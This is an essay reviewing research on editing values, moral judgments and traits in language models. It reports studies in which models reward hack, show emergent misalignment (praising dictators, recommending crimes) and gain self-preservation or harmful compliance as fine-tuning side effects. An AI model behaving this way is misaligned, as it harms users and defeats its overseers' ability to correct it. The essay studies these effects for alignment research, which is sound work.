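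A second corpus did have its intended effect. These documents said that models which reward hack tend to judge ethical questions by consequences. A model trained on them did this much more often after it learned to cheat, while learning to cheat without the documents made no meaningful difference. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but have trouble overriding an old one, in this case the link between cheating and bad behaviour. This resembles an edit that adds a stronger signal for Japan without changing the weights that encode Lena Hart's old citizenship.

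The explanation is still tentative because the two corpora differed in size and subject as well as in whether they opposed an existing association, and the researchers tested only one model in one training environment. They trained with LoRA on about 200 million tokens, far less text than had built the old association in pretraining. A larger or more specific corpus might override that association.

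## Editing values and traits

Jose and Stastny's documents made a model describe reward hacking favourably without breaking its existing association between cheating and bad behaviour. An attitude like this is harder to edit and to check than a fact such as citizenship. The question of which country Lena Hart is a citizen of has one right answer, so an editor can check the triple (Lena Hart, citizen of, Japan) by asking it and looking for the word "Japan".

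A value has more parts than a fact and no single answer word. Suppose engineers want a model to put honesty above kindness. The value has a holder, which might be the assistant that users talk to, a character in a story, or people in general. Its object is honesty. It also has a priority, because most models already favour both, and the edit matters only when the two conflict.

Training a model on frank replies could make the assistant franker, but it could also make the model write franker characters in its stories or overestimate how much most people like frankness. The assistant might also pick up a blunt tone and still hide bad news.

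All three senses of "shared slot" can apply to values and traits. With a shared role code, the holder of a value would be marked the same way for every value. With a shared filler code, honesty would have the same representation whether the assistant or a character holds it. With a shared entity record, many of the assistant's traits would depend on one representation of its character. The table compares a shared record with separate associations.

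| After training the assistant to put honesty above kindness | Shared record of the assistant's character | Separate associations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty in unfamiliar kinds of conversation | Rises | Rises mainly where the conversation resembles the training examples |
| The assistant's other traits | Can shift along with honesty | Shift only where the examples also expressed them, or where codes overlap |
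| Liars in the assistant's stories | Still lie, if the model binds the new value to the assistant | Still lie, unless the story resembles the examples |

Most experiments measure only part of what having a value involves. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI value as a behavioural trait that a model can express in its text, partly because surveys of human values presuppose an agent with coherent preferences. This definition makes values easy to count, but a reply that expresses honesty doesn't show whose honesty it is, or what the model would give up for it.

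### Moral judgments as triples

The most direct approach treats a moral judgment like a fact. In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) write each moral judgment as a triple of an action, a verb and a judgment, then change the judgment. For example, one edit changes what cheating on an exam illustrates from "dishonesty" to "creativity". GPT-4 generated most of the dataset, which has 300 specific actions for each of four ethical frameworks: deontology (ethics based on rules), care ethics, virtue ethics and utilitarianism.

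They tested five methods, mainly on GPT-2 XL, an old and small model. Two of the methods, SERAC and IKE, don't change the original weights. SERAC sends relevant questions to a second model, and IKE puts examples of the edit in the prompt.

| Share of prompts that get the new judgment | Original wording | Verb reworded | Action reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
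| ROME | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

ROME drops from 1.00 to 0.27 because it uses the action as the subject. Its key therefore comes from the words "cheating on an exam", and "committing academic dishonesty" produces a different key.

Ripa and Davies suggest that LoRA did better because models store moral reasoning in a more distributed way than facts. But the results don't establish this, because ROME's dependence on the subject's wording would produce the same pattern for facts. Ripa and Davies also found almost no change in judgments about neighbouring actions, but they consider this test limited. It measured changes in the probability of particular words, which can be tiny if those words were already improbable.

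These edits also leave out most of what makes something a value. "Cheating illustrates creativity" doesn't attribute a value to anyone or rank creativity above anything else. One of the utilitarian edits replaces "biodiversity" with "tourism" as what funding wildlife conservation protects, which is closer to a factual claim than a moral one.

### What it takes to change a priority

Ji (2026), in *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, studied a choice that depends only on which of two values takes priority. A community group can run either a workshop it has promised or one that would help more people. Ji trained small models to keep the promise, then tried to edit their weights so that they would choose to help more people instead.

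Ji's model received a signal indicating which question to answer. In the first edit, Ji replaced the weights for "Which option should the group choose?" with those for "Which option helps more people?" Across 12 models, the share of conflicts in which the model chose the larger group rose from 0% to 100%, and factual accuracy stayed at 100%. But the model was now answering a factual question whenever someone asked it for a recommendation. It broke a promise in order to help five people, whether the promise was to two people or four.

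A more demanding target reveals this shortcut. It requires the model to still keep a promise when the other workshop would help only one or two more people, and the edited models failed every such case.

Ji then built a model that reads the descriptions, estimates how many people each option helps, and gives each option the score

n + w_p

where n is the number of people and w_p is the weight of the commitment. Training had set w_p to about 12 for an ordinary promise and 24 for a formal pledge. Ji lowered them to 2.5 and 4.5. A promised workshop for three people now scores 5.5, so it beats an unpromised one for five and loses to one for six. With a formal pledge it scores 7.5, so it beats one for six and loses to one for eight. The edited model made all four of these choices.

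The edited models switched to the larger group in every case where they should have when the promise was ordinary, and in 83.3% when it was a formal pledge. The failures came from misreading a room number as a number of people. Where no switch was called for, the models kept promises as often as before the edit.

This is the clearest example of an edit that changes a priority without changing the facts, but Ji designed the model so that the priority was two visible numbers. Nobody has found such numbers in an ordinary language model. The experiment is more useful as a warning about tests, because a model can choose as intended in every conflict and still have the wrong priorities.

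### Training a model towards or away from one value

Fine-tuning can lower one value while leaving a model's answers about others nearly unchanged. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) had three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters rate 594 statements from 1 to 6. The statements expressed ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, achievement and benevolence. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy for each value, training it to rate that value's statements 1 and to give the model's earlier ratings for all the others.

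On statements left out of training, ratings of the target value fell by 2.26 to 2.57 points on average, while ratings of the other values moved by only 0.18 to 0.56. However, training had explicitly held the other values' ratings in place, much as LEGIBLE's extra loss term holds other people's countries in place. The result shows that an editor can protect listed values in the format used for training, but not that the values were separate before the edit.

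To see whether the change reached moral judgments, Nie and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. GPT-4o had labelled each post with the value at stake and the verdict that someone who cared less about it would favour. The measure was

gain = Σ_i w_i (p_i after − p_i before)

where p_i is the probability of each of three verdicts. The weight is 1 for the verdict that fits caring less, −1 for the one that fits caring more, and 0.5 for the remaining one. Moving ten percentage points from the second verdict to the first gives a gain of 20%.

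The average gain was 5% in Falcon3 7B, 11% in Llama 3.1 8B and 19% in Qwen3 8B. Conformity failed in all three models, with gains between −2% and −4%, even though its survey ratings had fallen. Most of the conformity statements were about following rules or holding back. When the researchers rewrote them to describe active choices, the gain rose to between 2% and 4% in every model. Rewriting the statements for three other values in the opposite way reduced their gains. If training had changed a general commitment to conformity, the wording should matter less, so this looks more like learning an association with a way of talking.

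Without such protection, training a model to express one value tends to increase related values too. Arora and colleagues used existing pairs of replies in which only one reply expressed a chosen value, and trained models to prefer that reply. They did this for 15 values in eight open-weight models, then had another model label the values in replies to 6,360 prompts about political topics. Training for creativity also increased innovation, and training for justice increased fairness. Sometimes a contrasting value appeared. When they took models that had already been through post-training (the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) and trained them for deception, the most common values in the replies were transparency and accountability.

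Training for one value also affected safety. Models trained for positive values such as empathy, honesty and legality refused more harmful requests, as did models trained for privacy, while models trained for violence or deception refused fewer. Training for creativity, a seemingly harmless value, reduced refusals the most. Models used more empathetic and validating language whatever value they were trained for, which Arora and colleagues consider a risk because it can make models sycophantic.

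The safety results reflect both training and prompting, because the trained models were also instructed in a system prompt to express the value. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, the target value appeared in 2.8% of replies at first, 4.5% after training alone, 42.9% with the prompt alone and 48.8% with both. The prompt therefore probably caused much of the change in instruction-tuned models.

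The training data could also explain why related values rise together. A reply that argues for justice usually mentions fairness, so training on such replies teaches both directly. This could happen even if the model represented justice and fairness separately.

### Traits that move whatever the target

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured spillover among 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism, power-seeking and caring about the user. They tried to keep the traits separate by having a judge score every example answer for all 24, then replacing questions that brought in unintended traits.

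They raised each trait in up to four ways: a system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, the base version of it that had not been through post-training, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The spillover from trait A to trait B is

S(A → B) = score on B after raising A − score on B before

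on a scale standardised for each trait. On average, the other traits moved about a quarter as far as the target.

Some harmless-looking targets had worrying effects in all three models. Fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84, and fine-tuning a model to claim that it is sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10. In people, cooperativeness correlates with agreeableness and care for others, but fine-tuning for cooperation lowered both in the models.

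The best way to predict what fine-tuning would do to one model was to look at what it had done to the others.

| Predictor of spillover from supervised fine-tuning | Rank correlation with actual spillover |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the other models on the same trait | 0.71 |
| Putting the trait in a system prompt | 0.58 |
| Average effect of fine-tuning on all the other traits | 0.58 |
| Forecast by Claude Opus 5.5 | About 0.35 |
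| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| Spillover in the opposite direction, from B to A | 0.18 |

Results from other models also predicted spillover from reinforcement learning (0.63) and from system prompts (0.83). This could mean that different models share a structure of values, in which cooperation connects to compliance in a fixed way.

The third row of the table weakens that conclusion. Its forecast for the effect of A on B ignores A completely and uses only how far B moves when researchers train for other things. Hunter and colleagues call this general movement drift. Spillover can be thought of as a sum of two parts,

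S(A → B) = d_B + s(A, B)

where d_B is the drift in B and s(A, B) is specific to the pair. Only s(A, B) says anything about whether the model links the two traits.

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on other traits lowered its care for the user by 0.99 on average. Drift alone would therefore account for a fall of about 1 after training for narcissism, but a researcher who trained the model only for that trait might infer that it links narcissism with indifference. Drift may also explain part of the agreement between models, if the same traits tend to shift in all of them.

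In Qwen3.5-9B, the drift is mostly back towards the base model. Across the 24 traits, it had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the assistant. Fine-tuning for almost anything seems to undo some of what post-training added. The assistant's traits could still depend on something they share, but that would be the assistant's training as a whole rather than a link between particular values.

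Such links can also be tested for symmetry. If cooperation and compliance shared one representation, raising either should raise the other. Spillover in one direction predicted spillover in the other at 0.56 for reinforcement learning but 0.18 for supervised fine-tuning. This result rules out the simplest kind of shared representation for supervised fine-tuning, though a model could still have one that affects some traits more than others.

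The way the traits cluster is better evidence for shared structure. Hunter and colleagues subtracted the average spillover for each method and looked for groups of traits that still rose and fell together. The same three groups appeared in all three models. The first contains narcissism, power-seeking, risk-taking and sycophancy. The second contains agreeableness and care for others, with punitiveness at the opposite end. The third contains honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics.

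These groups didn't show up clearly in a model's activations. An earlier experiment on Qwen3-8B-Base measured how fine-tuning on each of 24 traits shifted the activations on neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of shifts pointed in broadly similar directions, largely because of shared drift. With the common part removed, the shifts for traits that were opposites in behaviour were no more opposed than those for random pairs. The experiment looked at one layer at a time, so the structure could be elsewhere. Still, a model need not store traits in distinct slots for them to form clear groups in its behaviour.

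### Ethical side effects of factual edits

Factual edits may also unintentionally change a model's ethical answers. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) found signs of this after only ten ROME edits in a row to Llama-3-8B.

The original and edited models gave free-form answers to the same prompts. One language model described a difference between the two sets of answers, and another used the description to guess which model had written answers it hadn't seen. A statistical test removed descriptions that didn't help with the guessing. On prompts about 135 attitudes and personality traits, an average of 41 descriptions passed the test.

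The edited model more often endorsed maximising utility and gaining dominance, and more readily justified harm or deception. Tests that compared only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word had shown almost no change. CounterMoral's check for side effects also relied on word probabilities, so it could have missed shifts like these.

The evidence for an ethical shift is weaker than the number of descriptions suggests. A language model summarised the descriptions into themes, and the researchers did not test the themes separately. The descriptions that passed were only moderately useful for telling the models apart. Their average score was 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

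The edited model also ignored many prompts and wrote instead about politics in Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. At least one of the edits concerned Albania's capital, Tirana, so the edited material was leaking into many unrelated answers. Repeated ROME edits can damage a model, and a damaged model may lose some of its usual moral caution. Comparing the edits with random weight changes of the same size would help show whether anything connects these facts to ethics.

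### Emergent misalignment and the assistant's character

The best-developed case for a shared representation of the assistant's character comes from emergent misalignment, in which narrow harmful training makes a model harmful in unrelated ways. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

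One explanation is that the model treats its training examples as evidence about who it is. An assistant that secretly writes unsafe code is probably malicious in other ways, whereas a teacher who writes it on request is not. Later studies seemed to support this explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers extracted "persona vectors" by comparing a model's activations under evil and kind system prompts, and found that harmful fine-tuning moved models along these vectors. Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different harmful datasets had nearly the same misalignment direction.

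If training updates a record of the assistant's character, the record should exist before the training. Nadaf looked for it in an ordinary Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct model by having the model read the same response twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Since only the description changed, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. For each of four topics, Nadaf reduced these differences to a set of four main directions. The sets for different topics overlapped about 650 times as much as random sets would.

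Nadaf then applied the same kinds of test that Yona and colleagues had used on entity cells, removal and activation. Removing the subspace means replacing every activation h with

h − UUᵀh

where the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace.

| Change to the model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Harmful fine-tuning with the subspace removed throughout | 0.0% |
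| Harmful fine-tuning with a random subspace removed throughout | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, subspace added at increasing strength | 0.0% to 45.4% |

Adding a random vector of the same length caused no misalignment. Removing the subspace during fine-tuning still prevented all the misalignment when Nadaf left out the part that overlaps with a known direction for assistant-like behaviour. So in this model, removing a small set of directions can prevent bad behaviour on many topics and adding them can cause it, as we would expect if they held a shared record of the assistant's character.

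The removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful task it was being trained on. Nadaf suggests that being a reckless adviser may be part of the misaligned character. But the experiment doesn't show whether the removal eliminated that character or the ability to represent a bad character at all. Nadaf also couldn't reproduce the original contrast in behaviour. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version.

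Keeping the weight updates out of the subspace had no effect, and three attempts to edit the weights after training left the misalignment in place. After one of these edits, the model became misaligned again when Nadaf added the subspace at the same strength as before, and about 97% of the directions the edit had tried to clear returned. Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model's activations eliminated only about a third of the bad answers. All three weight edits translated the subspace into weights in the same way, so a better translation might work.

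Other work supports parts of this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception, sarcasm and manipulation in four models. Strengthening individual features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rate almost back to normal. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three attention heads matter in several misaligned models and that one model's activations there can partly replace another's.

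Training on falsehoods may have similar effects. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that training a model against its own beliefs can induce misalignment, and builds on an earlier finding that training on invalid solutions to maths problems makes models more inclined to evil. If so, an edit that teaches a model something it recognises as false may also teach it that it is the kind of assistant that says false things.

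### The case against a single character

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from training data. Using the model's activations before the harmful training, they measured the distance between each of 822 test prompts and the average training prompt. Prompts closer to the average got more evil answers after the training. The rank correlation between distance and how evil the answers were averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The relationship is probably weaker for single prompts, because they averaged answers over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best fit, but it appeared in many layers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that activations from before the training could predict alignment scores after it.

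The format of the training data mattered too. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, misalignment fell by about half on average. If the misalignment came from the model drawing conclusions about its own character, content should matter more than format.

In Olmo-3.1-32B, the misalignment direction was not common to all the training datasets. The directions from training on bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had one of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the medical-advice direction lowered it to 1.3%.

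This affects how strong Nadaf's evidence is. Nadaf found that three separately trained models had moved in nearly the same direction, but all three had learned from bad advice (medical, financial and sporting), so the similarity may reflect a shared format as well as a shared character. The subspace from the original model is stronger evidence because code was one of its four topics.

Distance from the training data and character are compatible explanations. A model could have one representation of a malicious assistant that some prompts activate more than others, and prompts close to the training data would probably activate it most. Li and colleagues reply that telling a model to be evil produces no such pattern. The average correlation between distance and evil was indeed only −0.08, but it ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across the four models. Their evidence is good against a complete switch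 to an evil character that behaves the same everywhere, but weaker against a shared representation that influences some conversations more than others.

Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful documents written by people did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same content rewritten as instructions and replies did. Both explanations fit this result. If the model keeps track of who holds a value, a reply in the assistant's voice is much stronger evidence about the assistant than a stranger's document. If distance matters instead, replies have more effect because they look more like the test questions. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by training on dialogues in which a named character, not the assistant, gives the harmful replies.

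### How far the parallel with entities goes

Experiments have tested some of the parallels between values and facts about entities. Others are only analogies so far.

| Finding about entities | Possible counterpart for values | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One representation gives access to many facts | One subspace controls bad behaviour on many topics | Tested by removal and addition, mainly in one model |
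| Overlapping codes spread an edit | Prompts close to the training data change most | Tested as a correlation |
| An item can have the same code in different roles | The assistant's own malice and a character's malice share a code | Indirect evidence |
| A tag ties an attribute to its entity | A tag ties a value to its holder | Analogy |
| An edit can replace one filler and leave the rest | An edit can change one priority and leave the rest | Tested only in small models built to expose the priority |

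The indirect evidence for a shared filler code comes from another of Nadaf's experiments, which blocked harmful training from changing the weight directions that misaligned models have in common. This slightly reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers but greatly reduced its ability to portray a competent bad character on request. Blocking random directions did not have this effect on the portrayal. The model may use some of the same machinery to be malicious and to write about malice, which would make it hard to remove one without the other.

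No one has yet tested whether a model ties a stored value to a particular holder. Bogdan and Lindsey showed that models bind traits to characters described in a prompt. Nadaf compared a reckless speaker with a careful one, keeping the words the same, but these were two versions of one speaker, not two holders of different values.

To test whether an edit changes only the assistant's own value, researchers could train the assistant to put honesty above kindness, then give it conflicts between the two in three settings: speaking for itself, playing Lena Hart (a character the prompt describes as kind to a fault), and predicting what most people would do. If so, only the answers it gives when speaking for itself should change, and patching the representation of the speaker from one setting into another should also transfer the priority.
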